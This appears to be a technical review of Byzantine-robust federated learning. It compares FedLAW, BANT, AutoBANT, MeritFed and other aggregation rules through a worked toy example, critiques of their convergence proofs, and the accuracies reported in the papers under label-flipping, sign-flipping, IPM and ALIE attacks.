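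The expression also rewards long updates, which an attacker can exploit. Suppose worker 4 sends (42.5, 0) in both exchanges, the vector that moved the model to (−5, 0) under plain averaging. The average of the new updates is then (6.25, 0), which points in the attacker's direction because its vector is larger than the sum of the other three. Worker 4's h is 57.7, while the honest workers are all below −8. The server gives worker 4 the maximum weight of ½, and the model moves to (−10.5, 0), with a trial loss of 66 compared with 18 under plain averaging. AutoBANT resists the same vector because the server's own gradient opposes it.

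FedLAW therefore needs the server to clip the updates, shortening any that exceed a fixed length. Parsa and colleagues assume in their analysis that no Byzantine update is longer than the longest honest one, and propose clipping to enforce this. In the example, the longest honest update at the start has length 1.118. If the server shortens worker 4's vectors to that length, h is 0.019 for worker 4 and 0.070 for workers 1 and 2, so the server excludes worker 4. A real server has to choose the limit without knowing which updates are honest.

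### Honest workers whose errors cancel

The penalty on disagreement affects honest workers too. Optimising the trial loss rewards workers 1 and 2 because their sideways errors cancel, but FedLAW penalises them for the distance between their updates. With worker 3 at the cap of ½, Φ in the first round is 0.164 if workers 1 and 2 get a quarter each, and falls to 0.141 if one of them gets ½ and the other gets nothing.

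FedLAW does not reach that lower value immediately, because it takes one step per round and workers 1 and 2 start with equal weights. If those two weights stay exactly equal, worker 3 reaches the cap in the third round. The weights settle at (¼, ¼, ½, 0) and the model at (0.75, 0).

That balance is unstable. If worker 1 gets slightly more weight than worker 2, for instance because of a lucky batch, the model moves towards worker 1's optimum. This lowers worker 1's loss and raises worker 2's, so the next step widens the gap. Near the balance point, the difference grows by about a quarter each round. Eventually worker 2's h falls below worker 4's. At that point the server drops the honest worker and readmits the attacker with a weight of about 0.06.

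With a cap of ⅓, this cannot happen, because all three honest workers return to ⅓ after every round and worker 4 stays excluded. Allowing unequal weights therefore carries a risk as well as a possible benefit. The example exaggerates the risk because it has few workers and a large weight step size. In Parsa and colleagues' experiments, the weights usually stabilised within 20 rounds.

### Minimising or maximising over the weights

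Learned weights are meant to exclude attackers and to correct label imbalances in the honest workers' data. Parsa and colleagues say this correction gives FedLAW better "representational fairness".

In the example, FedLAW gives the most weight to worker 3, the honest worker with unusual data, because the model starts close to that worker's optimum. If the model starts at (2, 0) instead, with the same data and the same attack, worker 3 has the highest loss. After one round, FedLAW gives it a weight of 0.258 and gives workers 1 and 2 weights of 0.371 each. The weights depend on how well the model currently fits each worker's data, and the model will often fit a worker with rare data badly.

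Methods designed to protect such workers do the opposite and maximise over the weights. Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019), in *Agnostic Federated Learning*, start from the observation that the data used for training may not match the people who will use the model. In their example, most of the training data come from expensive phones, 70% of whose owners are technical users, while only 5% of the people with other phones are. They propose to solve

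minimise over x the value of (maximise over w the sum Σ w_i f_i(x))

The inner maximum puts the weight on the worker or group with the highest loss, so training has to reduce that loss. Mohri and colleagues call this good-intent fairness.

One of their proofs uses two groups in which every member has the same input. In the first group the label is always 1, and in the second it is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Training on the average gives label 1 a probability of ¾, and the second group's loss is 0.837. Maximising over the weights gives a probability of ½ and lowers that loss to 0.693. Minimising over the weights without a cap would put all the weight on the first group. The model would then give label 1 a probability of 1, with a loss of zero for the first group and an infinite loss for the second.

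ARFL and the agnostic federated learning of Mohri and colleagues use the same penalty, Σ w_i²/m_i up to constants, to keep the weights near the workers' shares of the data. Both methods therefore make a worker's weight a linear function of its loss, but the weight decreases with the loss in ARFL and increases with it in agnostic federated learning.

For the three honest workers in the example, the approaches lead to these final models:

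| Method | Weights of workers 1 to 3 | Final model | Losses of workers 1 to 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FedLAW, u = ½, workers 1 and 2 tied | 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | (0.75, 0) | 0.156, 0.156, 0.031 |
| Equal weights | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (0.833, 0) | 0.139, 0.139, 0.056 |
| Agnostic federated learning | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | (1, 0) | 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 |

FedLAW makes the workers' losses more unequal than equal weights do. Agnostic federated learning makes the losses equal, and it gives worker 3 no weight because the model can fit that worker's data as well as it fits the others' without using worker 3's updates.

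A defence cannot just switch to maximising, because corrupted data also produce high losses. If worker 4's data have their optimum at (−1, 0), agnostic federated learning gives it 47% of the weight and settles at (0.0625, 0), far from every honest worker. The server cannot tell from the loss alone whether a worker needs protection or exclusion. ARFL and FedLAW give less weight to workers with high losses, which is reasonable against bad data but penalises honest workers with rare data.

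FedLAW's gradient term can offset this to some extent, since a worker whose data the model fits badly usually has a longer gradient. The differences between honest workers' losses may also be small. Under a backdoor attack with very uneven data, Parsa and colleagues found that honest losses differed from their average by about 0.04 on MNIST and 0.01 on CIFAR-10. But the weights carry over from round to round, so small differences add up. With η = 0.01, a loss that stays 0.04 above average lowers a worker's weight by 0.0004 each round. If 120 workers started with equal weights, this alone would reduce that worker's weight to zero in about 20 rounds.

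Their main experiments left little room for rebalancing in any case. They used 200 workers, set s to the true number of honest workers, and capped each weight at 1/(s − 10). With 40% attackers, s is 120 and the cap is 1/110, so no worker could get more than about 9% above an equal share of 1/120, and at least 110 workers had to have some weight.

The way they divided the data also prevented unequal weights from correcting the missing labels. They split the workers into ten groups of 20, one for each label. In the more uneven division, 90% of the images with a given label went to its own group, and the rest were spread evenly over the other nine. The attackers filled whole groups, so excluding them removed most of the images with those labels. The remaining images were spread evenly over the honest workers, so about 1% of each honest worker's data came from each missing label. Any weighting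 of these workers therefore gives the missing labels the same small share. The honest groups were also equal in size, so equal weights already balanced the other labels. Any advantage FedLAW had in these tests did not come from correcting an imbalance between labels.

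## What the convergence proofs guarantee

The four-worker example shows how each method responds to a few attacks, whereas a convergence proof covers every attack that its assumptions allow, including untested ones.

### The honest average as a benchmark

Suppose G of the n workers are honest in some round, and let ḡ be the plain average of their updates. The weights that produce ḡ, 1/G for each honest worker and zero for everyone else, are among those the server searches. If the search ends within δ of the lowest possible trial loss, then

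f̂(x_new) ≤ f̂(x − γḡ) + δ

The number δ is the solver error. The attackers' updates do not appear on the right-hand side, so they cannot raise this limit. Tupitsa and colleagues base MeritFed's proof on this inequality, and Molodtsov and colleagues do the same for AutoBANT.

The rest is the usual analysis of gradient descent. Assume that the trial loss is L-smooth, which means that moving the model a distance r changes the gradient by at most Lr. In the simplest case, ḡ is exactly the gradient of the trial loss. With γ ≤ 1/L, a step along it lowers the loss by at least (γ/2)‖∇f̂(x)‖², so the server's own step lowers it by at least that much minus δ. Over T rounds, the total drop cannot exceed the initial gap Δ, the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. Adding up the rounds gives

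average of ‖∇f̂(x)‖² over T rounds ≤ 2Δ/(γT) + 2δ/γ

The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. The solver error is divided by γ because a shorter step makes less progress, so the same error cancels a larger share of that progress.

A small gradient means the loss is nearly flat around the model. If the loss is convex, the model is then close to optimal. For a neural network, the flat region may be a poor local minimum, and none of these theorems rules that out.

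### The bounds for BANT, AutoBANT and MeritFed

MeritFed's theorem adds sampling noise to this picture. Here G counts the workers whose data come from the target worker's distribution, including the target, and σ² is the variance of their gradients. With γ ≤ 1/(2L), the average squared gradient of the target's loss is at most

2Δ/(γT) + 2Lγσ²/G + 2δ/γ

The target benefits from the other workers in the group through the division by G. The theorem assumes nothing about workers outside the group, so they may send anything.

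AutoBANT aims to minimise f, the average of the workers' losses. Molodtsov and colleagues state their similarity assumption, which covers the server and every honest worker, as

‖∇f_i(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ δ_1 + δ_2‖∇f(x)‖², with δ_2 at most 1/12

With γ ≤ 1/(13L), their Theorem 2 limits the average squared gradient of f to

4Δ/(γT) + 6Lγσ²/G + 3δ_1 + 4ζ(N) + 4δ/γ

The term ζ(N) covers the error from having only N trial examples instead of the server's whole distribution. It is multiplied by 2 in the paper's main text but by 4 in the appendix proof.

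For BANT, Theorem 1 gives

4nΔ/(βGγT) + 6Lγσ² + 3δ_1 + 4ζ(N)

BANT computes its weights by a formula, so it has no solver error. The factor n/(βG) measures how much honest progress the formula might lose. BANT weights each worker by its drop in trial loss, and weighting numbers by their own size never lowers their average. The weighted drop is therefore at least the plain average over all n workers, with harmful updates counted as zero. In the worst case, only the G honest workers contribute to that average. The server also takes only a share β of each weight from the current round, so the guaranteed progress is βG/n times the average honest worker's progress.

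The table gives the factor in front of each term, with values for n = 10 workers, G = 3 and β = 0.5.

| Term | BANT | AutoBANT | MeritFed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Initial gap, Δ/(γT) | 4n/(βG) = 26.7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient noise, Lγσ² | 6 | 6/G = 2 | 2/G = 0.67 |
| Heterogeneity, δ_1 | 3 | 3 | none |
| Trial-data error, ζ(N) | 4 | 4 | part of δ |
| Solver error, δ/γ | none | 4 | 2 |
| Largest γ allowed | 1/(13L) | 1/(13L) | 1/(2L) |
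| Convex loss required | yes | no | no |

By these bounds, BANT needs 6.7 times as many rounds as AutoBANT to shrink the first term to the same size. BANT's noise term is also three times as large, because it tests the updates one at a time and its proof doesn't account for noise canceling between them.

AutoBANT has these advantages, but its bound includes an extra term for the solver error δ. With L = 1, Δ = 1, σ² = 1 and γ = 1/13, the first two terms add up to 0.81 for BANT and 0.21 for AutoBANT after 1,000 rounds. The solver error adds 52δ to AutoBANT's total, so AutoBANT has the better bound if δ is below about 0.012. This threshold falls to 0.006 as the number of rounds grows.

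Tupitsa and colleagues prove a stronger result for losses that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the gap to the minimum. The gap shrinks by a factor of 1 − γμ per round until it reaches a floor of σ²γL/(μG) + δ/(γμ). Their appendix multiplies the solver term, δ/(γμ), by T, but this factor should not be there, because errors from earlier rounds shrink along with the gap.

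### What the solver has to achieve

AutoBANT's theorem does not require a convex trial loss, but it takes the solver error δ as given. If the trial loss is convex, mirror descent reaches an accuracy of δ in about log(n)/δ² steps. This guarantee does not extend to neural networks, so the theorem does not establish how large δ might be for them.

However, the proof only requires the server's weights to do about as well as the honest average, which is a weaker condition than being near-optimal. In the first round of the example, ten steps of mirror descent beat the honest average, but one step does not. A real server cannot make this comparison because it does not know which workers are honest.

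Longer training makes the solver's task harder. Setting γ proportional to 1/√T, the usual way to reduce the noise term, makes 4δ/γ grow with √T unless δ shrinks in proportion to γ. Given the convergence rate of mirror descent, the solver needs a number of steps per round proportional to T to keep 4δ/γ constant.

### Errors from the trial data

The terms 3δ_1 and 4ζ(N) stay the same however long the server trains.

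The first reflects the difference between the trial loss, which the server lowers, and the workers' average loss, which it is meant to lower. In the example, if f is the honest workers' average loss, worker 1's gradient always differs from the average gradient by (0.167, 0.5) up to sign, so δ_1 is 0.278 and 3δ_1 is 0.83. But the squared gradient norm of f at the starting model is only 0.69, so a server that never trained would also meet the bound. AutoBANT does much better than the bound in practice, approaching (1, 0), where the squared gradient norm of f is 0.028.

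The stated factor of 3 also seems too small. Following the constants through the proofs gives about 6.5δ_1 for both BANT and AutoBANT.

The second term comes from a lemma that bounds the squared difference between the gradient on the trial examples and the gradient on the server's full distribution. With high probability, the bound holds for all models in a bounded region at once and falls in proportion to 1/N, up to logarithmic factors. But the notation omits the bound's dependence on the number of parameters, d, and the first step of the proof alone multiplies the error by d. Molodtsov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, which has about 11 million parameters, using 500 trial examples, so d/N is about 22,000. The lemma shows that more trial data help, but an operator cannot use it to determine how many examples are enough.

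The lemma has to cover all models at once because the server uses the trial examples to choose its next model. Molodtsov and colleagues point out that the proof for Zeno does not account for this. Zeno draws new trial examples every round, and its proof treats the trial loss at the new model as an unbiased estimate of the true loss. But the server selected the updates that look best on those same examples, so the new model's trial loss will tend to be too low.

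MeritFed's theorem has no separate term for trial data because it measures the solver error, δ, on the target's true loss. If the server estimates that loss on a validation set, δ also includes sampling error. Tupitsa and colleagues cite a worst-case result that a μ-strongly convex loss requires about 1/(μδ) validation examples, or L/μ if that is larger.

Optimisers such as Adam weaken the guarantees further. If the optimiser's scaling factors lie between α and Γ, the heterogeneity and trial-data terms are Γ/α times larger for the scaled versions of BANT and AutoBANT. For Adam, α is the small constant that prevents division by zero, often 10⁻⁸. The experiments with BANT and AutoBANT used the Adam versions.

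### Why one honest worker can be enough

All three bounds hold with G = 1. This does not contradict the two-camp proof from the first section, which applies only to a server without trusted data. A server with such data can test which camp's answer fits it, however few workers that camp has.

The guarantee for one honest worker is modest. With G = 1, AutoBANT's noise term is the same as for a server that uses only that worker's updates, so the theorem doesn't show that the other workers improve training. Tupitsa and colleagues note that MeritFed converges even if every worker except the target is Byzantine, but in that case the target could have trained alone with the same guarantee. For BANT with ten workers and β = 0.5, the factor multiplying the initial gap rises to 80.

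ByGARS has a guarantee that does not require any honest workers, but only against a narrow class of attacks. Regatti and colleagues proved that the model converges to the optimum if the loss is strongly convex, all data come from one distribution, and each attacker multiplies its true gradient by random noise whose distribution never changes. The weights have to adapt faster than the model. In ByGARS++, worker i's weight then settles near κ_i‖∇f(x)‖², where κ_i is the mean of its multiplier, and the combined update is close to

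(κ_1² + … + κ_n²) ‖∇f(x)‖² ∇f(x)

The aggregated update points in the right direction as long as at least one κ_i is nonzero, even if all of them are negative. The proof does not cover ALIE, whose updates are not multiples of the true gradient, or an attacker that behaves honestly until its weight is large and then reverses its gradient.

### Errors that no server can avoid

Even with trial data, some error from heterogeneity is unavoidable. Suppose the server is the only honest participant and its loss is ½x², with a single parameter x. The optimum of the workers' average loss could be at √δ_1 or −√δ_1, and both possibilities satisfy the similarity assumption. If the attackers send the same messages in both cases, the server ends up with the same model. In at least one case, the squared gradient of the average loss at that model is δ_1 or more. AutoBANT's heterogeneity term is therefore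 within a small factor of the best possible when the server is the only honest participant.

A server without trial data faces a different limit, which depends on the number of attackers b. Suppose b workers send the gradient c, another b send −c, and the remaining n − 2b send zero. Either of the first two groups may be the Byzantine one. The honest average is −bc/(n − b) in one case and bc/(n − b) in the other, so any rule is off by at least bc/(n − b) in one of them. Now let H² be the average squared distance between the honest gradients and their mean. In this example it equals b(n − 2b)c²/(n − b)², so

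squared error ≥ H² b/(n − 2b)

With 200 workers, the error is at least 0.35H for 20 attackers, 1.41H for 80 and 7.0H for 99.

Published lower bounds have the same form. In their bucketing paper, Karimireddy and colleagues showed that heterogeneity leaves a squared gradient at least proportional to H² times the fraction of attackers. Allouah and colleagues proved that if the disagreement also grows with the average gradient, at the rate B from the first section, the denominator becomes n − (2 + B²)b, so the error grows without bound as b/n approaches 1/(2 + B²).

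Without trial data, a server's unavoidable error vanishes as the number of attackers falls to zero. AutoBANT's term 3δ_1 remains even when every worker is honest, because the trial loss and the average loss have different optima. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer trial data to a good fixed rule when attackers are rare and the trial data are unrepresentative.

### FedLAW's resilience theorem

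Parsa and colleagues also compare the chosen weights with equal weights on the honest workers. However, FedLAW's objective Φ is based on the losses of the workers it includes, some of which may be attackers, so a low Φ does not by itself show that the honest workers are making progress. The proof must first show that the included attackers' gradients are close to those of the honest workers.

Their Theorem 2 bounds the distance between the expected combined update F and the average honest gradient g. It requires these conditions:

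- 2b + 2 ≤ n, so honest workers are in the majority.
- No Byzantine update is longer than the longest honest one.
- The differences between honest workers' gradients and losses are bounded.
- The weights minimise Φ exactly.
- γ is at most 1/L and at most C/(2L‖g‖²), where C is defined below.

Leaving out further positive terms multiplied by Lγ, the bound is

‖E[F] − g‖ ≤ √(2b(ε/γ + C)) + 2bH/√(n − b) + e

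where C = 2H² + 4bK²/(n − b) + terms for sampling noise. Here ε is the average difference between honest losses and their mean, K² limits how much any honest gradient's squared length differs from that of g, and e is the noise from small batches. If the right-hand side is shorter than g, the expected update points within 90 degrees of the honest average.

This condition is very strict at the scale of the experiments. With 200 workers and 80 attackers, the term 2H² in C contributes 17.9H and the second term of the bound contributes 14.6H, totaling 32.5H. Even if all the other terms were zero, H would have to be below about 3% of the length of g. But K is at least H, because the honest gradients' squared lengths exceed the squared length of g by H² on average. Including K raises the total to at least 42H and lowers the threshold to 2.4%.

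In the four-worker example, H is 57% of the length of g, so the theorem guarantees nothing, yet FedLAW still excludes the attacker in the first round.

The limit on the step size makes the condition even harder to meet. For the bound to be shorter than g, 2bC must be less than ‖g‖². The last condition in the list then requires γ to be below 1/(4bL), which is 1/(320L) with 80 attackers. The loss term 2bε/γ therefore exceeds 8b²Lε, and so must ‖g‖². But the squared gradient norm of a non-negative L-smooth loss is at most 2L times the loss, so the honest workers' average loss would have to exceed 4b²ε, or 25,600ε in this example.

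Parsa and colleagues argue that ε is small in practice, and they measured 0.04 on MNIST. Even at that value, the direction guarantee applies only if the average loss is above 1,000. A classifier that guesses uniformly among ten digits has a loss of 2.3, so the guarantee cannot apply to a realistic experiment of this size.

Much of this gap comes from the proof rather than from FedLAW. With 40% attackers, the sum of the two H terms grows with the square root of the number of workers, from 7.3H for ten workers to 32.5H for 200, while the lower bound stays at 1.41H because it depends only on the fraction of attackers. The proof replaces √b with the much larger b in one step. Keeping √b would cut the second H term from 14.6H to about 2H with 200 workers.

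The theorem also describes a different procedure from the one Parsa and colleagues run. The proof uses the tightest cap, which makes the included workers' weights equal. It also assumes that the server finds the best group of n − b workers, although there are about 10⁵⁷ ways to choose 120 workers from 200. FedLAW instead takes one projected gradient step per round, and the main experiments used a looser cap. The theorem therefore does not show whether unequal weights, the method's main novelty, help.

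The proof also assumes that the server has the true losses of all workers. Parsa and colleagues treat false losses in a separate theorem. Its bound grows with the gap between the losses of the honest workers that the server drops and the false losses of the attackers it keeps.

### FedLAW's convergence theorem

Theorem 3 covers training over many rounds. It assumes a fixed model step size below 1/L and a weight step size η that shrinks towards zero, slowly enough for its sum to be infinite but fast enough for the sum of its squares to be finite. It also assumes that the bias and variance of the combined update converge.

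Under these assumptions, the changes in the weights shrink toward zero, and the weights approach a critical point of Φ, where small changes to them give no first-order improvement. For non-convex losses, the average squared gradient ends up on the order of the squared bias plus the variance. For strongly convex losses, a similar bound holds for the gap between the weighted loss and its minimum.

If the losses and gradients stay bounded, one projected step changes the weights by at most 2η times the length of the gradient of Φ. Since η tends to zero, these changes would fade under any attack, so the fact that they fade is not evidence of resilience.

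Parsa and colleagues state that the final bias is no larger than the bound in Theorem 2. But that bound requires the best weights, and Theorem 3 provides only a critical point. Neither Φ nor the set of allowed weights is convex in general, so a critical point may be far from the best choice.

The gradient in Theorem 3 is also the gradient of the loss weighted by FedLAW's learned weights, not of the honest workers' average loss. In the example, when FedLAW settles at weights of (¼, ¼, ½, 0) and the model (0.75, 0), the weighted loss has a gradient of exactly zero, but the honest workers' average loss has a gradient of length 0.083.

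## Measured accuracy under attack

The proofs are too loose to predict how accurate a trained model will be, so the evidence for learned weights comes mostly from experiments. Molodtsov and colleagues tested BANT, AutoBANT and SimBANT with few workers, often with more than half of them malicious. Parsa and colleagues tested FedLAW with 200 workers and an honest majority.

### Trial-loss methods on photographs and heart recordings

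Molodtsov and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 200 rounds. They divided the images among ten workers, 5,000 each, and gave the server 500 trial images.

Their second dataset consists of private heart recordings (electrocardiograms, or ECGs) from five hospitals. Each hospital is one worker with 10,000 to 20,000 recordings, and the server uses 100 recordings from a public collection as trial data. The model learns to detect one heart abnormality at a time, and they measure it by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged recordings that show the abnormality) and recall (the share of recordings with the abnormality that the model flags).

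The main results are for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The published error rates imply that about 6.6% of the test recordings show it. A model that flagged every recording would therefore get an F1 score of about 0.12, so scores near that are worthless. On CIFAR-10, random guessing gives an accuracy of 0.10.

| Test, with share of attackers | Plain average | FLTrust | BANT | AutoBANT | SimBANT |
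| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **CIFAR-10, accuracy** | | | | | |
| No attack | 0.902 | 0.767 | 0.864 | 0.906 | 0.909 |
| Label flipping, 50% | 0.207 | 0.694 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.855 |
| Sign flipping, 40% | 0.624 | 0.254 | 0.856 | 0.839 | 0.852 |
| Sign flipping, 60% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.846 | 0.783 | 0.827 |
| Random gradients, 50% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.846 | 0.898 | 0.865 |
| IPM, 50% | 0.832 | 0.519 | 0.751 | 0.847 | 0.827 |
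| IPM, 70% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.725 | 0.666 | 0.623 |
| ALIE, 40% | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.856 | 0.882 | 0.878 |
| **Atrial fibrillation, F1** | | | | | |
| No attack | 0.811 | 0.800 | 0.830 | 0.781 | 0.790 |
| Label flipping, 60% | 0.041 | 0.753 | 0.777 | 0.276 | 0.774 |
| Sign flipping, 60% | 0.116 | 0.179 | 0.792 | 0.243 | 0.760 |
| Random gradients, 60% | 0.126 | 0.174 | 0.809 | 0.748 | 0.712 |
| IPM, 60% | 0.738 | 0.123 | 0.704 | 0.695 | 0.753 |
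| IPM, 80% | 0.036 | 0.125 | 0.676 | 0.690 | 0.783 |
| ALIE, 40% | 0.123 | 0.123 | 0.770 | 0.585 | 0.705 |

On CIFAR-10, all three BANT methods kept working under every attack, while FLTrust's accuracy fell to chance level under four of the seven. AutoBANT was more accurate than BANT by about four points without an attack, five under random gradients and nearly three under ALIE. It was about six points less accurate than BANT under the 60% sign-flipping and 70% IPM attacks.

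The losses probably occur because mirror descent leaves every attacker with a small weight. Random gradients mostly cancel when the server sums them, so small weights do little harm. Under IPM, all seven attackers send the same vector, so their small contributions add up. BANT blocks such updates completely.

Molodtsov and colleagues remark that AutoBANT is slightly weaker under random gradients and ALIE. Its F1 score on atrial fibrillation under ALIE is consistent with this, but its final accuracies on CIFAR-10 show the opposite.

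The CIFAR-10 figures have no error bars, and AutoBANT's may vary a lot. In the same paper's separate test of how many solver steps AutoBANT needs, its accuracy under 40% ALIE is 0.715 with the number of steps used in the main experiments, compared with 0.882 in the table above. This gap is larger than any difference between AutoBANT and BANT on CIFAR-10.

### AutoBANT's failure on atrial fibrillation

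On the heart recordings, AutoBANT's F1 score fell to 0.276 under label flipping and 0.243 under sign flipping. Five repeated runs varied by only about 0.02, so chance does not explain the drop. Under label flipping, the model still found 96% of the recordings with atrial fibrillation, but it also flagged 35% of those without it. About one in six flagged recordings showed the condition, compared with two in three for BANT.

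AutoBANT does not withstand every attack here, although Molodtsov and colleagues state that their methods withstand all the attacks on all the benchmarks. The small trial set may be part of the cause, since AutoBANT also failed on CIFAR-10 when they cut its trial data to 100 images.

The failure did not extend to the other three abnormalities tested. Under 60% label flipping, AutoBANT scored lower than BANT for first-degree AV block, a delay in the heart's electrical signal (0.373 against 0.455), but higher for left bundle branch block, another conduction fault (0.502 against 0.370).

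It also scored slightly higher for premature ventricular beats, but those figures are doubtful. Seven of the twelve methods have the same results to three decimals under label flipping and sign flipping, which suggests a copying error.

### When an attack reverses the average

Plain averaging did surprisingly well in some rows of the table, and a short calculation shows why. Let p be the share of attackers and ḡ the average honest update. If the data are evenly divided, the attackers' true gradients also average about ḡ, so the plain average is roughly

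- (1 − p)ḡ − pḡ = (1 − 2p)ḡ under sign flipping
- (1 − p)ḡ − 0.5pḡ = (1 − 1.5p)ḡ under IPM, with the multiplier of −0.5 used here

Sign flipping reverses the average only if more than half of the workers attack, and IPM only if more than two thirds do. At 50%, IPM shortens the average to a quarter of ḡ. The optimiser, Adam, makes up for much of the lost length by rescaling its steps. Plain averaging reached 0.832 accuracy in that test, higher than BANT and SimBANT. At 70%, the average becomes −0.05ḡ, and accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.

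The results on heart recordings follow the same pattern. When 60% of workers used the IPM attack, plain averaging had a higher F1 score than BANT or AutoBANT, but when 80% did, plain averaging was useless. An operator who expects this attack from half the workers or fewer would gain little from BANT, and would lose accuracy on CIFAR-10 by using it.

High attack rates also leave less usable training data. When 70% of the ten workers are attackers, the honest ones hold only 15,000 of the 50,000 images, so even a perfect defence would lose some accuracy. Molodtsov and colleagues do not report the accuracy of a plain average of the honest workers alone, which would separate this loss from the damage done by the attack.

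BANT reached 0.846 with 50% random gradients but 0.751 with 50% IPM. The honest workers have the same amount of data in both tests, so IPM harms BANT beyond the loss of data.

### Baselines that did worse than no defence

Under 40% sign flipping, FLTrust's accuracy was 0.254, far below the 0.624 of plain averaging. This is hard to reconcile with its formula, which gives zero weight to any update that points away from the server's own and so should remove a reversed gradient whenever it accepts the true one.

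FLTrust scores each worker's update by comparing it with the server's, not with those of other workers, so the score doesn't rely on an honest majority, although Molodtsov and colleagues say that FLTrust does. A more plausible explanation for its low accuracy is that the server's update, trained on only 500 images, was a poor reference. If noise gives an honest update a negative cosine with the server's update, the reverse of that honest update has a positive one, and FLTrust keeps the reversed one. Even without an attack, FLTrust's accuracy was 13 points lower than that of plain averaging.

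Other baselines raise similar doubts. VR Marina, for example, scored 0.100 on CIFAR-10 even without attackers. It never learned the task, so its scores under attack don't measure its robustness.

Centred clipping did much better when combined with nearest-neighbour mixing, which replaces each update with the average of its closest neighbours and was proposed in *Fixing by Mixing*. The combination reached an accuracy of 0.887 under 50% label flipping and 0.923 under 50% IPM, beating all three BANT methods in both cases without using trial data. But its accuracy fell to chance level under 40% ALIE and whenever attackers were in the majority. The BANT methods therefore have their clearest advantage in those harder cases.

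### Zeno and the assumed number of attackers

Zeno's guarantee holds only if b, the number of updates it discards, is at least the number of attackers. On CIFAR-10, Molodtsov and colleagues set b = 3, although every attack involved at least four of the ten workers. The guarantee therefore does not cover Zeno's poor results there, including an accuracy of 0.100 under ALIE.

On the heart recordings they tried three values. These are the F1 scores for atrial fibrillation with five workers:

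| Test | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | BANT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No attack | 0.787 | 0.806 | 0.707 | 0.830 |
| Label flipping, 3 attackers | 0.110 | 0.753 | 0.619 | 0.777 |
| Random gradients, 3 attackers | 0.089 | 0.770 | 0.696 | 0.809 |
| IPM, 4 attackers | 0.066 | 0.730 | 0.715 | 0.676 |
| ALIE, 2 attackers | 0.091 | 0.717 | 0.705 | 0.770 |

With b = 3, Zeno is close to BANT throughout, and its lowest score is slightly higher than BANT's. Setting b too low ruins the model, while setting it one too high lowers the F1 score by about a tenth when there is no attack. It is therefore safer to overestimate b when the number of attackers is unknown.

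The IPM row shows how sharp the threshold can be. One worker is honest, and the four attackers each send −0.5 times the honest update. With b = 2, the server keeps the honest update and two forged ones, which cancel exactly. With b = 3, it keeps the honest update and one forged one, which average to 0.25 times the honest update. That is enough to train a good model, even though b is still below the number of attackers.

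The number of attackers does not explain every failure. The ALIE attack involved only two, so b = 2 met Zeno's requirement, yet the F1 score was still 0.091. Some forged updates may have outranked honest ones, because an ALIE update can lower the trial loss, but that alone would not explain why removing one more update raised the score to 0.717.

### Uneven data, more workers and a ranking task

To test uneven data, Molodtsov and colleagues divided each class of CIFAR-10 among ten workers in random shares drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α makes the shares more unequal as it gets smaller. They used α = 1 and α = 0.5, and three attacks: 50% random gradients, 40% ALIE and 70% IPM.

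With α = 1, AutoBANT passed 80% accuracy after about 100 rounds, roughly half as many as BANT needed. SimBANT fell between the two. With α = 0.5, BANT's accuracy varied widely from round to round, while AutoBANT and SimBANT improved smoothly and peaked at 85% to 88%.

The difference is consistent with how the two methods evaluate updates. A worker whose data is mostly cats and dogs sends an update that improves the model on those classes and may worsen it on others. BANT tests this update alone and blocks it if the trial loss rises, while AutoBANT can combine it with updates from workers that have the other classes.

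The peak accuracies of 85% to 88% are not comparable with the final accuracies in the first table, where AutoBANT finished at 66.6% under 70% IPM on evenly divided data. Molodtsov and colleagues tested no other defences on the unevenly divided data, so their methods can only be compared with each other there.

In another test they divided CIFAR-10 evenly among 100 workers, giving each a tenth as many images as before. Because of the computation required, they tried only the ALIE attack with 40% of workers attacking. All three methods still learned, but more slowly, over 800 rounds. BANT's accuracy dipped periodically, and AutoBANT's became noisier. They attribute the noise to the harder search over 100 weights and to the small weights that attackers still receive, which add up to more with 40 attackers than with four.

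The third task was to rank search results, using a public dataset of 30,000 queries with documents that people had rated for relevance. The measure, NDCG@5, is higher when a model puts relevant documents near the top of its first five results. A document with rating y at position i adds (2^y − 1)/log₂(i + 1) points, and the total is divided by the best total possible. If a query has one document rated 2 and one rated 0, the score is 1 when the document rated 2 comes first and 0.63 when it comes second.

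For this task, Molodtsov and colleagues report learning curves instead of final numbers, and conclude that their methods again outperform the baselines, including under 50% label flipping and 50% random gradients. Label flipping is a realistic threat here because human raters often disagree or make mistakes. The result extends the evidence beyond classification, but only for attacks that their methods had already mostly handled well.

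### FedLAW against fixed rules

Parsa and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST and a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10. Of the 200 workers, 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% were malicious. They used both the uneven division described earlier, in which 90% of each label's images went to one group of workers, and a milder one in which 60% did.

The tests cover five attacks: label flipping, sign flipping, a backdoor, ALIE, and a double attack in which some attackers flip signs while others send randomly perturbed model parameters. Each test was run five times.

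Bulyan was the strongest baseline overall. It uses Krum repeatedly to select a group of updates, then averages the values nearest the median for each parameter. On CIFAR-10 with 40% attackers and the less uneven data, FedLAW reached 70.5% accuracy under label flipping and Bulyan reached 62.2%. Under sign flipping with the more uneven data, FedLAW reached 59.4% and Bulyan 56.2%. The standard deviations were about 2 points or less, so both leads are probably real. Under label flipping with the more uneven data, FedLAW led by 58.9% to 53.6%, but Bulyan's results varied by about 10 points between runs.

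Bulyan's guarantee holds only when fewer than a quarter of the workers are attackers, so it did not apply in the tests with 30% or 40% attackers. With 10% attackers, most methods scored about the same. FedLAW and plain averaging both scored about 92.6% under label flipping on MNIST with the milder heterogeneity, so there was almost nothing to gain from a defence.

The results on MNIST with 40% attackers and the more uneven data show FedLAW's main strength and weakness. The figures are accuracies in percent.

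| Attack | FedLAW | Bulyan | Centred clipping | Huber rule | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label flipping | 87.5 | 87.5 | 54.5 | 54.8 | 56.1 |
| Sign flipping | 87.4 | 83.8 | 10.0 | 55.4 | 10.0 |
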